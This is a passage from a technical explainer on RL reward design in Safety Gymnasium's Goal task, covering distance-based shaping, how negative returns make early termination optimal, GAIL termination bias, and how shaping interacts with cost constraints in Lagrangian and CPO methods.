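| Reaching one goal from 1.5 away, ending 1.0 further from the next | 1.2 − 1.0 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Reaching one goal from 1.5 away, ending 2.5 further from the next | 1.2 − 2.5 | 1 | −0.3 | 1 |

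In the last episode, the robot completed the task once and still scored less than a robot that never moved. Its return is 1 − 1.3k, where k is the distance scale, so it is negative for any k above about 0.77. In an episode without a completed goal, k changes the size of the total but not its sign.

The route between the first and last distance does not affect the undiscounted return. A robot that swings wide around a hazard loses some reward on the way out and regains it all on the way in, so it earns as much from that goal as a robot that drives straight through. The detour only takes up time in which the robot could have reached more goals.

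### What a negative total means when every episode has the same length

Safety Gymnasium's documentation lists only one way for this task to end, the time limit of 1,000 steps. The robot cannot shorten the episode, so a negative total gives it no incentive to quit. A negative total here means that the robot earned less reward than it would have by standing still. The next section covers tasks that the agent can end, where a negative total does create an incentive to quit early.

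Safety Gym has two exceptions. By default, the program ends the episode if it fails 10,000 times to find a free place for a new goal. It also ends the episode, with a reward of −10, if the physics simulator raises an error. Neither is much use as an escape from a bad episode, because the first can only happen just after the robot has reached a goal, and the second loses far more reward than the retreats in the table.

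Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) note in *SB-TRPO* that the total reward can be negative if the agent moves significantly away from the goal. The formula shows that even a small retreat is enough if the robot has not reached any goals. This can happen even if the robot has no tendency to avoid the goal. If it starts 1.5 units from the goal and drives 1 unit in a random direction, its final distance averages about 1.67, because most directions take it farther away. Its average return is therefore about −0.17. An untrained agent that wanders about will often start with a return slightly below zero for this reason alone.

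Caution can also make the total reward negative. An agent that has learned to avoid the hazards, but not yet how to get past them, may back away from the area where the goals appear. Some of the safe learning methods that Wagner and colleagues tested had negative average returns on the level 2 Goal task, which a later section examines. We cannot tell from the sign alone whether an agent is being cautious or wandering aimlessly.

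The dense reward carries information that a sparse reward would lose. With k = 0, the idle robot and the retreating robot both score 0. With k = 1, the idle robot still scores 0 but the retreating robot scores −1.5, so a policy-gradient method can make the retreat less probable before the robot has ever reached a goal.

A total of zero is harder to interpret. The robot may have stood still, circled the goal at a constant distance, or driven off and come back. It may also have reached one goal from 1.5 away and then moved 2.2 farther from the next. An average of zero over many episodes can also result when half of them return 1.2 and half return −1.2. The simplest remedy is to record the number of goals reached separately from the distance reward. It also helps to look at individual episodes with unusually low returns, since one simulator error, with its reward of −10, lowers the average of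 ten episodes by about 1.

Even with a fixed episode length, a mistake in the learning program can affect the agent. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the widely used Gymnasium interface for reinforcement learning environments, reports in *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* that many programs treated a time limit as a termination. In the Goal task, this mistake trains the critic as if nothing could follow step 1,000. By default, Safety Gym does not show the robot how much time remains, so the critic cannot tell a state at step 1,000 from the same state at step 10, and the error affects its estimates for both.

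### The missing discount factor

The distance term looks like potential-based shaping with the potential Φ = −k × distance. The potential-based version would be

γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = k(last distance − γ × present distance)

The code leaves out γ, so its reward is lower than the potential-based one by (1 − γ) × k × current distance on every step. Wagner and colleagues trained all of their methods with γ = 0.99, a common choice, which makes the difference 0.01 × k × distance. In effect, the agent receives proper potential-based shaping plus a small penalty on every step for being far from the goal. At a distance of 1.5 and with k = 1, the penalty is 0.015 per step.

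Resetting the stored distance also departs from the theorem. The goal's position is part of the state, so when the goal jumps from 0.3 to 1.5 away, the potential falls by 1.2k, and a potential-based term would subtract roughly that amount. The code doesn't subtract it, so each goal is worth about 1.2k more than its bonus.

This second departure makes the robot keener to reach goals, which the designer wants anyway. The charge for distance usually pushes in the same direction, but it can conflict with a long way round. Take a slow robot that moves 0.01 per step and starts 1.5 from the goal, with hazards placed so that the only safe route first leads 1 unit directly away from the goal. Counting the first goal only, and with k = 1:

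| Behaviour | Undiscounted return | Discounted return, γ = 0.99 | Discounted bonus alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal through the hazards, 120 steps | 2.2 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Safe route, 320 steps | 2.2 | −0.27 | 0.04 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The safe route is better than standing still under the bonus alone, but worse once the distance reward is added, because the robot loses reward at the start, when it counts almost fully, and regains it only after discounting has shrunk it. The discounted charge totals about 1.80 on the safe route, against 1.50 for standing at the starting point forever. The bonus is worth only 0.04, which does not make up the difference, and later goals, reached directly at the same speed, would add only about 0.06. An agent that never crosses the hazards would therefore do best on its training objective by staying where it is.

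This layout is extreme. Hazards in Safety Gym have a default radius of 0.3, and a robot can usually pass one by moving sideways, which barely increases its distance from the goal. A faster robot also loses less reward to discounting. But the example shows that the invariance theorem does not cover this reward, and that evaluating by undiscounted return can miss the problem because the direct and safe routes score the same.

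Putting γ back into the term would remove the penalty, but potential-based shaping can inflate an idle agent's undiscounted return, as it did in the corridor. Researchers usually evaluate agents on this task by that return. With γ = 0.99 in the term, a robot standing still at a distance of 1.5 from the goal would receive 0.015 on every step, or +15 over 1,000 steps. A robot drifting steadily from 1.5 to 3.0 away would receive about +21. The retreating robot would score higher than the idle one, and both would score higher than a robot that reached several goals under the present reward.

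The version without γ has a practical advantage because standing still always scores zero and a net retreat always lowers the score. A designer who wants the theorem's guarantee can train with γ in the shaping term and evaluate the agent by another measure, such as the number of goals reached.

### When even a good policy has a negative total

Many other tasks give a dense reward of minus the distance to the target on every step. In Reacher, for example, a two-jointed arm has to move its fingertip to a target. According to the Farama Foundation, the reward is minus the distance from fingertip to target, with a further deduction for large motor commands. Neither part can be positive, so the best possible total is zero, which only an arm that starts on the target and never moves could achieve. An arm that starts 0.2 metres away, closes the gap evenly in 10 steps and stays there receives −0.9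 before the deduction for motor commands, while one that never moves receives −10 over the default 50 steps.

In the Goal task, this kind of reward would change the totals as follows. The robot again moves 0.01 per step, each new goal appears 1.5 away, and both columns include a bonus of 1 per goal:

| Behaviour over 1,000 steps | Distance gained, each step | Minus distance, each step |
|---|---|---|
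| Driving straight to each goal, reaching eight | +18 | about −900 |
| Standing still, 1.5 away | 0 | −1,500 |
| Drifting steadily from 1.5 to 3.0 away | −1.5 | about −2,250 |

The three behaviours rank in the same order under both rewards. Under the second, however, a negative total is useless as a warning, because even a robot that reaches eight goals has a large negative total. Interpreting a total of −900 requires knowing what an idle robot would score from the same starting position. That score varies with the layout, whereas under the first reward it is always zero.

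The two rewards are more closely related than the table suggests. For an agent that trains with γ = 0.99, the missing γ adds a penalty of one hundredth of the distance to the goal. Safety Gymnasium's distance reward is therefore a mild version of the reward in Reacher, plus terms that depend only on where each goal appears and where the robot leaves it.

Difference-of-distance rewards can also work less well when the distance has to be estimated. *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans* (2022) trained a network on videos of people to estimate how far a scene is from its goal, then used the estimate to reward a robot. Minus the estimated distance on every step worked better as a reward than the change in the estimate, possibly because it was less noisy. The distance changes little in one step, so the errors in the two estimates can outweigh the change. Safety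 Gymnasium avoids this problem by calculating the distance exactly from the simulated positions, but a designer who uses the same formula on a real robot with a camera may run into it.

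## Checking that ending the episode early does not pay

In many tasks, unlike Safety Gymnasium's Goal task, the agent can end the episode, for example by falling over or stepping into lava. The rest of the episode is then worth zero. If every way of continuing has a negative value, the best policy ends the episode as soon as it can, even in a way the designer regards as failure.

### The price of carrying on

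Suppose every step gives a reward of −0.1, reaching the goal gives 1, and γ is 0.99. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, use the same step and goal rewards on a grid with lava. If the agent takes N penalised steps and collects the goal reward on the next one, its discounted return is

−0.1(1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹) + γᴺ = −10(1 − γᴺ) + γᴺ = 11γᴺ − 10

Suppose the agent can also step straight into a pit, which ends the episode with a reward of 0.

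| Penalised steps before the goal (N) | Discounted return for going to the goal | A penalty on quitting must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.46 | 0 |
| 9 | +0.05 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 20 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | −3.34 | 3.34 |
| 200 | −8.53 | 8.53 |

From N = 10 onwards, the pit is the better choice. A penalty just above 1.0 prevents this at N = 20, and a penalty of 10 prevents it at any distance, because with discounting the return for reaching the goal never falls as low as −10. Without discounting, the return is 1 − 0.1N, which has no lower limit, so no single penalty works at every distance.

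Quitting can be the best policy even when the pit is far away. If the agent must take m penalised steps before it can jump in, quitting has a return of −10(1 − γᵐ), which is higher than the return from reaching the goal whenever N is at least m + 10. For example, an agent 60 steps from the goal and 50 from the pit does best to walk to the pit.

These figures are for an agent that knows the way to the goal. An untrained agent that wanders through a long episode without finding the goal gets a return close to −10, so in its experience quitting is better even when the goal is two steps away. A penalty of 1.1 is enough to keep the best policy from quitting at N = 20, but it may not stop an untrained agent from learning to quit. A penalty above 10 makes quitting worse than endless wandering.

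The designer can also raise the goal reward or lower the step penalty. At N = 200, going to the goal gives a higher return than quitting if the goal reward is above about 65 or the step penalty is below about 0.0015. The step penalty is often unnecessary, because without it the return is γᴺ, which is always positive and already favours the shorter route. A potential-based shaping term with zero potential at terminal states doesn't affect the problem, since it changes the returns for quitting and finishing by the same amount.

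A designer can introduce a step penalty by accident. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) adds a "fear" reward meant to keep an agent away from danger. One version of this reward was slightly negative on every step, and episodes became shorter. According to the paper, the reward penalized the agent for staying alive, which made ending the episode optimal.

*Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured a similar effect in a model that repairs its own images over several rounds and declares when it has finished. The main version penalized the model by 0.5 for declaring an incorrect image finished. A second version added a bonus for stopping on a correct image and a penalty of 0.5 for editing one that was already correct. These changes lowered the break-even confidence for stopping from 1.0 to 0.5. The model then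 stopped on 112 incorrect images, all but four of its final failures, and accuracy fell from 82 to 79. The comparison used a single random seed, but the direction of the effect agrees with the break-even calculation.

### When every step pays

If the step reward is +0.1 instead, finishing after N steps is worth 10(1 − γᴺ) + γᴺ = 10 − 9γᴺ. This rises from 1 towards 10 as N grows, so the agent gets the highest return by never finishing. Finishing would be better only if the goal reward exceeded 10, the value of collecting 0.1 forever.

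Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of both cases. They study AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn any computable environment. The model allows the probabilities of the agent's next observation to add up to less than 1, and the paper interprets the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. They show that an agent that maximises value behaves as if death led to a state where the reward is always zero.

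Two theorems follow for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, as long as some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best. In a task that never ends, the same shift would leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

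The theorems apply only when all rewards have the same sign, so they do not cover cases like the pit, where each step gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal gives 1. In such cases, the designer has to calculate the value of continuing to the end of the episode. Martin and colleagues also suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so. They acknowledge that such an agent would also be a safety risk.

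In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) plotted the effect for a controller that has to keep a simulated pendulum upright. The controller multiplies the pendulum's angle by a parameter, θ, to get the torque. The cost on each step is the squared angle plus the squared torque. Because θ is the only parameter, they could plot the average cost of every possible policy. The best policy has θ near −0.1, but there is a false optimum near 0, where the pendulum hangs down and the controller uses little torque.

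Ending the episode when the angle passes 2 radians removed this false optimum, since the pendulum could no longer hang down for the rest of the episode. But it created a new one at θ = 0.5, where the controller pushes the pendulum over the limit to stop the costs. The new optimum disappeared when Hämäläinen and colleagues either added a bonus for every step before termination or converted each cost x into a reward of e⁻ˣ, which lies between 0 and 1. They recommend termination with non-negative rewards as a default, although the converted rewards slowed progress in a separate pendulum test. This default suits balancing, where the aim is to last longer, but in a task with a finishing line, positive rewards on every step give the agent an incentive to delay.

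### Termination bias in imitation learning

The sign of the reward can also mislead researchers about what an agent has learned. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a state and action came from an expert rather than from the agent, and the agent's reward increases with D. One common reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, and another, log D, is always negative. Most implementations give no reward after the episode ends, so the first reward favours long episodes and the second favours short ones, regardless of what the expert did.

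*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the first bias with a three-state example. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent can instead go back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. With γ = 0.99, this detour gives a lower return only if the reward for the step from 1 to 2 is less than about 0.02 times the reward for the step into the goal. With an optimal discriminator, the two rewards are about 0.3 and 0.477, a ratio of 0.63, so the agent gets a higher return by taking the detour.

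Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, 2020) obtain a similar result for an idealised discriminator that gives a reward of R for an expert action and zero for any other. If the agent stops just short of the goal and alternates between the two kinds of action forever, its return is at least as high as the expert's whenever the discount factor γ satisfies γ ≥ 1 − γ², or γ ≥ 0.618. Most designers use a value well above that.

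Jena and colleagues also held D at 0.5, so the agent received a reward of log 0.5, or about −0.69, on every step, which gave it no information about the expert. It still learned to complete the simpler grid tasks, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. Success on such a task is therefore weak evidence of imitation. In tasks that could end in several ways, such as a room with lava or a choice of doors, agents with the always-negative reward learned worse policies.

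Kostrikov and colleagues address this by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, so that the discriminator can estimate whether the expert would have ended there. Jena and colleagues found that this also led to worse policies when episodes could end in several ways, and suggest that the method may not distinguish the expert's ending from a failure. They prefer the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative.

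Kostrikov and colleagues had already criticised that reward. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's actions, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end episodes early. Jena and colleagues' proof that the agent does best to follow the expert assumes a discriminator that already classifies actions perfectly, so it does not rule out this problem. Their experiments support the reward, but cover only five grid tasks with three random seeds each.

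*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tests that detect the bias directly. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until the time limit or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step gives +1 in one test and −1 in the other, so an unbiased method should keep alternating in the first test and end the episode in the second. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first test and did worse than random in the second. A third implementation succeeded only in the second. A designer can run both tests on any new imitation method before interpreting its results on a larger task.

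### Ending the episode as a safety device

Some safe learning methods end the episode on purpose when the agent breaks a safety rule. The agent then loses the reward it would have earned afterwards. This deters violations only if that reward is positive.

Let X be the expected discounted reward from the present step onwards. Ending the episode with probability δ, before this step's reward, changes X to (1 − δ)X. Multiplying this reward and all later ones by 1 − δ has the same effect. A violation therefore lowers X by δX, which is a gain for the agent when X is negative. With δ = 0.25, a violation lowers X from 4 to 3 but raises it from −4 to −3. In the worked example, an agent 20 penalised steps from the goal has X = −1.00. One violation with δ = 0.25 raises this to −0.75, and a second raises it to −0.56.

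*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) objects that multiplying the reward by zero after a violation increases the reward if it was negative. It also makes two violations count no worse than one. A factor between 0 and 1 avoids this second problem, because repeated factors multiply, but it still increases negative rewards.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) recognise this condition in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*. Their method ends the episode when the total cost exceeds its limit and gives a termination reward r_e. They prove that, in deterministic tasks, the best policy is the same as in the constrained problem if r_e is low enough. Their proof implies that r_e must be lower than the best safe policy's return minus the most an agent can collect up to its violation. A termination reward of zero is therefore low enough only if staying within the limit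 earns more than exceeding it.

Sun and colleagues tested their method in a maze with lava, where the agent loses 0.1 per step and receives 30 for each step on the target. Episodes last 32 steps, so an agent that stays safe but never finds the target loses at most 3.2. Any r_e below −3.2 therefore makes entering the lava worse than staying safe. The method succeeded in 10 of 10 runs on the easy version and 8 of 10 on the hard one, compared with 3 and 1 for PPO with an automatically adjusted penalty weight. However, it also used a network that summarises recent steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of termination. They added this network because ending episodes early confines the agent's experience to a small area.

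*CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations"; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) uses partial termination. On each training step, δ is calculated from the size of the worst violation. The reward is multiplied by 1 − δ, and the learning method treats δ as the probability that the episode has ended. The simulation continues, so the agent can learn to recover. The maximum δ is 1 for the most serious constraints, such as those on collisions of the robot's body or knees, and rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for the others.

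In simulation on flat ground, a four-legged robot trained this way exceeded its torque limits 0.5 per cent of the time and had an average return of 683. A competing constrained method exceeded them 8 per cent of the time and had an average return of 593. Ending the episode at every violation produced a return of 0, apparently because an untrained robot subject to more than 60 constraint terms got too little experience to learn from.

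Chane-Sane and colleagues assume non-negative rewards. They say this loses no generality for any reward with a lower bound, and note that a designer can add a constant to raise the minimum reward. But the constant changes how strongly the method discourages violations. In a task that never ends, adding b to every reward raises X by b/(1 − γ) and the penalty for a violation by δb/(1 − γ). With b = 0.1, δ = 0.25 and γ = 0.99, the penalty rises by 2.5 per violation. The constant therefore acts much like a penalty weight, and the designer has to choose it just as carefully. In a task that ends on success, the constant also rewards delay. This second problem does not arise for their robot, which only has to keep following a commanded speed.

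Later applications satisfy the condition to different degrees. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) train a simulated spacecraft with two arms to catch and stop tumbling debris. Every listed term in their reward is non-negative, and jerky movement reduces a positive reward instead of incurring a penalty, so the agent never gains by forfeiting future reward. The trained policy succeeded in 99.5 per cent of 1,000 trials.

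Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors*, use CaT to limit the force with which walking robots strike the ground. Their reward adds an imitation term, which is never negative, to a weighted skill term, which can be negative because it is the logarithm of a probability density. The formula includes no constant to offset negative values. They report that the robots moved more gently with the limits, which suggests that the total reward was usually positive in training, but the formula does not guarantee this.

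A positive X is also not enough if δ is tiny. CaT divides each violation by a running average of the largest recent violations of the same constraint. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues found that this weakened a limit on the spacecraft's speed. During the approach the spacecraft exceeded the limit by about 0.09 metres per second, so an excess of 0.01 while holding the debris gave a δ of only about 0.03. They replaced the constraint with a loose limit that always applies and a tight one that applies only during contact. Each limit had its own scale and the tight one had a higher maximum δ, so the same excess gave a δ of about 0.5.

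Termination can also be too strong a deterrent. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a robot learns to avoid the emergency stops that an expert triggers when its policy goes wrong. When the learning method treated each stop as a termination, interventions fell even with the added reward set to zero, but the success rate collapsed. The method now treats a stop as a cut-off, so the critic still uses the value of the next state.

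In the Goal task, ending the episode at a hazard could deter the robot from hazards or attract it to them, depending on the shaping term. Under Safety Gymnasium's distance reward, the robot can always stand still and earn 0, so ending the episode is never better than continuing optimally. If the reward at every step is instead minus the distance to the goal, a robot that stands 1.5 from the goal has a discounted return of −150 if the episode never ends. If hazards ended the episode without a penalty, the robot would do better to drive into one than to stay put.

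### What each remedy distorts

If ending the episode early gives a higher return than continuing, the designer can add an alive bonus for every step before termination, raise negative rewards to zero, or penalise bad endings. The table shows how these changes affect the discounted returns in the worked example, where the agent is 20 penalised steps from the goal.

| Remedy | Quit at once | Go to the goal | Wander forever |
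|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1.00 | −10 |
| Alive bonus of 0.1 per step | 0 | +0.82 | 0 |
| Alive bonus of 0.2 per step | 0 | +2.64 | +10 |
| Negative step rewards raised to 0 | 0 | +0.82 | 0 |
| Penalty of 2 for the pit | −2 | −1.00 | −10 |

*HuMBLE* (2026) trains walking robots with a constant survival reward, or alive bonus, to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive. The right size for this bonus is hard to choose. In the worked example, a bonus of 0.1 cancels the step penalty, but 0.2 makes wandering the best policy. If the agent may start up to 200 penalised steps from the goal, only a bonus between about 0.0985 and 0.11 makes going to the goal better than both quitting and wandering.

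The range is narrow because the bonus stops at the goal as well as in the pit. A bonus of b on every step until the end ranks policies the same way as a penalty of b/(1 − γ) at every ending, including success. This matters less for a walking robot with no finishing line, but a large bonus can still make the robot too cautious. Suppose standing still earns a bonus of 1 per step and walking earns 0.5 more. With γ = 0.99, standing still is the better policy once the risk of falling while walking exceeds about 0.5 per cent per step.

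*SafeExplorer* (2026) describes a simulated task for the four-legged Go1 robot in which the total reward on each step is clipped so that it cannot fall below zero. Continuing is then never worth less than ending the episode, and the designer has no bonus to tune. However, clipping hides differences between bad steps, so an agent whose reward is already zero has no immediate reason to avoid making things worse. If the reward for walking is 0.5 and the penalty for excessive torque is 0.8, the clipped total is 0, and it is still 0 if the penalty is 2.

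Clipping negative rewards to 0 is especially harmful to dense rewards that are negative by design. A reward equal to minus the distance to the goal becomes 0 everywhere, so it no longer guides the agent. Clipping also turns a reward for progress into the kind of positive-only bonus that led the bicycle agent to ride in circles, so potential-based shaping loses its invariance guarantee.

A terminal penalty, applied only to bad endings, leaves the rewards of all other episodes unchanged. Unlike an alive bonus, it also lets the designer treat the goal and the pit differently. Its main side effect is on risky routes. Suppose an agent heading for the goal has an unavoidable 10 per cent chance of falling into the pit at the end. At N = 20, the penalty must then exceed about 1.18, instead of 1.00, to make quitting worse than trying. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must exceed about 2.39. But with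 a 10 per cent chance, a penalty above 109 makes wandering forever better than trying to reach the goal.

**A calculated penalty.** Nangue Tasse and colleagues look for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy as safe as possible, whatever the task rewards. Their formula, for undiscounted tasks in which the best policy always reaches an ending, gives the unsafe ending a reward of

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C}

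R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. D is the largest expected number of steps to an ending, over all starting states and all policies that eventually reach one. C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. According to the paper, C is 1 in a deterministic task and falls towards 0 as outcomes become more random. The penalty therefore grows with the length and randomness of the task.

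According to their theorem, any penalty larger than the formula's value makes the best policy safe for every task reward in the range, and any smaller penalty makes it unsafe for all of them. The claim about smaller penalties is false as stated. Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe ending with a reward of 1 and an unsafe one, and the task's rewards lie between 0 and 1. The formula gives −1 for the unsafe ending, but −0.5 is enough to make the safe choice better. The formula can therefore give a far larger penalty than a particular task needs. In the worked example without discounting, a penalty just above 1 is enough at N = 20, while the formula gives at least 22.

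D and C are unknown in practice, so the algorithm estimates the penalty from the critic. When an episode ends unsafely, the algorithm replaces the reward with the critic's lowest value estimate so far minus its highest, or with the lowest reward so far if that is smaller. These extremes can only move apart during training, so one bad early estimate can leave the penalty permanently too large.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the algorithm on the lava grid, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Among fixed penalties between 0 and 5, large ones slowed learning and small ones led to unsafe policies. The learned penalty balanced learning speed and safety well. They also changed the Goal task so that touching a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. A standard policy-gradient method and two constrained methods with a cost limit of zero all earned high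 returns in short episodes that often ended in a collision. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate, but returns were lower and the robot took long detours.

The method applies only when unsafe states end the episode, and it treats all of them as equally bad. In the original Goal task, the robot can drive through a hazard and continue, so the designer needs a way to penalize each unsafe step.

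## Combining the shaped reward with a safety cost

A designer can use the cost signal in three ways: subtract it from the reward with a fixed weight, let the learning method adjust the weight during training, or leave the reward alone and allow only policy updates that keep the expected cost within its limit. This choice determines how much a change in the shaping term can affect safety.

### Fixed weights, adaptive weights and constrained updates

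With a fixed penalty weight λ, the agent maximises the return of r − λc, where r is the reward and c the cost. Suppose it has only two policies. The cautious one has an average return of 1 and an average cost of 10, and the bold one has an average return of 3 and an average cost of 50. Their penalised returns are 1 − 10λ and 3 − 50λ, which are equal at λ = 0.05. The bold policy has the higher penalised return when λ is below 0.05, and the cautious policy does when λ is above it.

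If the cost limit is 25, no fixed weight reliably produces the best solution within the limit. The agent either exceeds the limit by 25 or stays 15 below it. The best solution is to choose the bold policy at random in 37.5 per cent of episodes and the other policy in the rest, which gives an average cost of 25 and an average return of 1.75. At λ = 0.05 this mixture scores the same as either policy alone, so training with that weight does not favour it.

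The Lagrangian method adapts the weight during training. It looks for the policy that maximises, and the λ ≥ 0 that minimises, the expression

J_r − λ(J_c − d)

where J_r is the expected return, J_c the expected total cost and d the cost limit. In practice the method alternates between improving the policy for the present λ and updating the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

Here η is a small learning rate. The weight λ rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while it is below. In the example, with η = 0.0001, each update under the bold policy raises λ by 0.0025 and each update under the cautious policy lowers it by 0.0015. Once λ reaches 0.05, the method switches back and forth between the two policies and spends 37.5 per cent of its updates on the bold one. The cost averaged over training is then 25, but the policy at any one moment has a cost of either 10 or 50.

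A neural network can represent policies between these two extremes, but oscillation is still a problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, use the same update rule but replace J_c with a critic's estimate of future cost. They found that oscillations in λ disturbed the learning curves, and that raising λ's learning rate could make performance much worse. In their main experiments, λ's learning rate was a thirtieth of the policy's.

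Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a method from 2017, applies the limit to each update instead. It looks for the policy with the highest predicted return among those that are close to the current policy and have a predicted cost within the limit. If no nearby policy satisfies the limit, CPO ignores the reward for that update and only reduces the cost, as Van Havermaet, Khaluf and Simoens (2021) explain in *No More Hand-Tuning Rewards*. The designer does not have to choose a weight, but the predictions are approximate, and Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors for CPO's failure to fully meet the limit in almost all of their environments.

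### The case for a separate cost

The two-policy example shows why a designer cannot derive a fixed λ from a safety requirement before training. The right weight depends on the return and cost of both policies, which the designer does not yet know. A constrained method, however, can use a requirement such as "no more than 25 unsafe steps per episode" directly as the limit d.

Ray and colleagues also argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further does not make the system meaningfully safer. A limit on the cost expresses this directly, whereas a fixed penalty lowers the reward for every unsafe step, including those the requirement allows.

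An adaptive penalty, like a fixed one, does not ensure safety during training. For example, Zhang and colleagues start λ at 0, and it rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit.

One objection is that a designer can misspecify the cost function too. Ray and colleagues reply in part that the techniques for learning a reward function from human judgements can also learn a cost function. Their experiments don't test this claim, or their conjecture that cost functions transfer between tasks better than reward functions do.

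He, Zhao and Liu (2023) provide some support for the conjecture in *AutoCost*. They searched for an additional cost function on the Goal task with hazards and the simplest robot, then used it unchanged with other tasks, obstacles and robots. With a wheeled robot, both CPO and PPO with an adaptive penalty reached zero violations. With a four-legged robot, only PPO with the adaptive penalty did, and CPO failed to learn the task at all. This is a mild test of transfer, since every environment came from Safety Gym and used the same kinds of sensor.

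Keeping cost separate works as intended only if the reward contains no judgement about safety, and this is easy to get wrong when an unsafe event ends the episode. Van Havermaet and colleagues give an example on a grid where every step earns −1 and some tiles may end the episode in an unsafe state. The constraint is very loose, allowing up to a 90 per cent chance of an unsafe ending, and three paths satisfy it. The designer still has to give the unsafe ending some reward, and that number decides which path has the highest return:

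| Reward for an unsafe ending | Risky path (87.5% unsafe) | Middle path (10% unsafe) | Safest path (0% unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.00 | −3.80 | −8.00 |
| −10 | −11.75 | −4.80 | −8.00 |
| −100 | −90.50 | −13.80 | −8.00 |

The paper treats the middle path as correct. According to these figures, any reward between about −1 and −42 gives that path the highest return, but a designer would need to know the paths already to calculate this range. With a reward of 0, the risky path has the highest return because ending early stops the step penalties.

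Van Havermaet and colleagues found the same effect in a continuous navigation task where the reward was minus the distance to the goal. When unsafe endings earned 0, CPO learned to seek risk. Their modified method excludes the reward for unsafe endings from the agent's estimates and leaves safety entirely to the constraint. In another layout, they changed the reward for unsafe endings from −500 to −5,000. Plain CPO then avoided all risk and took a longer route, while the modified method performed as before.

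### Why potential-based shaping leaves the trade-off alone

The invariance theorem can be extended to a task with a cost limit in a few steps. Let J_r(π) be the discounted return of a policy π without shaping. If every terminal state has a potential of zero, potential-based shaping changes this return to

J_r′(π) = J_r(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

where E is the average over starting states. The shift is the same for every policy. The shaping term does not enter the cost signal, so J_c(π) stays the same and the same policies satisfy the limit. Subtracting one number from all their returns preserves their order. The best policy within the limit is therefore the same with and without shaping.

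The ideal penalty weight does not move either. For any policy and any λ, the shaped Lagrangian is

J_r′(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d) = [J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)] − E[Φ(s₀)]

At each λ, the same policy therefore maximises both versions. The Lagrangian method seeks the λ at which this maximum is smallest. Shaping shifts the maximum by the same constant at every λ, so that λ doesn't change. In the two-policy example, if shaping adds 5 to both returns, the returns still differ by 2 and the costs by 40, so the agent still switches policy at λ = 2/40 = 0.05.

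The derivation holds whether or not the cost in the limit is discounted, but the return must use the same γ as the shaping term. Ray and colleagues state their problem in undiscounted returns, so shaping leaves a small remainder, (γ − 1)Φ(s′), at each step, and the total varies by policy.

The result also applies only to the best policy, not to what happens during training. Good shaping may lead an agent to the goal and the hazards around it while an adaptive λ is still low. The agent could then incur more safety cost during training than it would without shaping, even if it ends with the same policy either way.

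### How other shaping changes the price of a hazard

Safety Gymnasium's distance reward is not potential-based, and changing its scale k changes how much reward the robot gains by crossing a hazard. Suppose each new goal appears 1.5 from the robot, and the robot earns 1.2k for the approach and a bonus of 1 on arrival. Going around the hazards takes 100 steps. Driving through one takes 84, which saves 16 steps but incurs a safety cost of 4 for the four steps inside the hazard.

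With k = 1, the robot earns a reward of 2.2 per 100 steps on the safe route. Crossing saves 16 steps, which the robot can use to earn another 16 × 0.022 = 0.352 on the way to the next goal. The penalty for crossing is 4λ, so crossing increases the net return when λ is below 0.352/4 = 0.088. Doubling the distance scale raises the reward to 3.4 per 100 steps and the threshold to 0.136.

| Distance scale k | Reward per 100 steps | Crossing pays when λ is below |
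|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.088 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 0.136 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 0.232 |

With λ fixed at 0.1, the robot would go round the hazards at k = 1 and through them at k = 2. Its total cost over a 1,000-step episode would rise from 0 to about 48, even though the hazards, the cost function and the penalty weight are the same. The designer may have thought of the larger k only as stronger guidance.

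This happens because resetting the stored distance makes each goal worth about 1.2k more than its bonus. Ignoring discounting, the robot would earn 1 per goal with a potential-based term, whatever the value of k, and the threshold would stay at 0.04.

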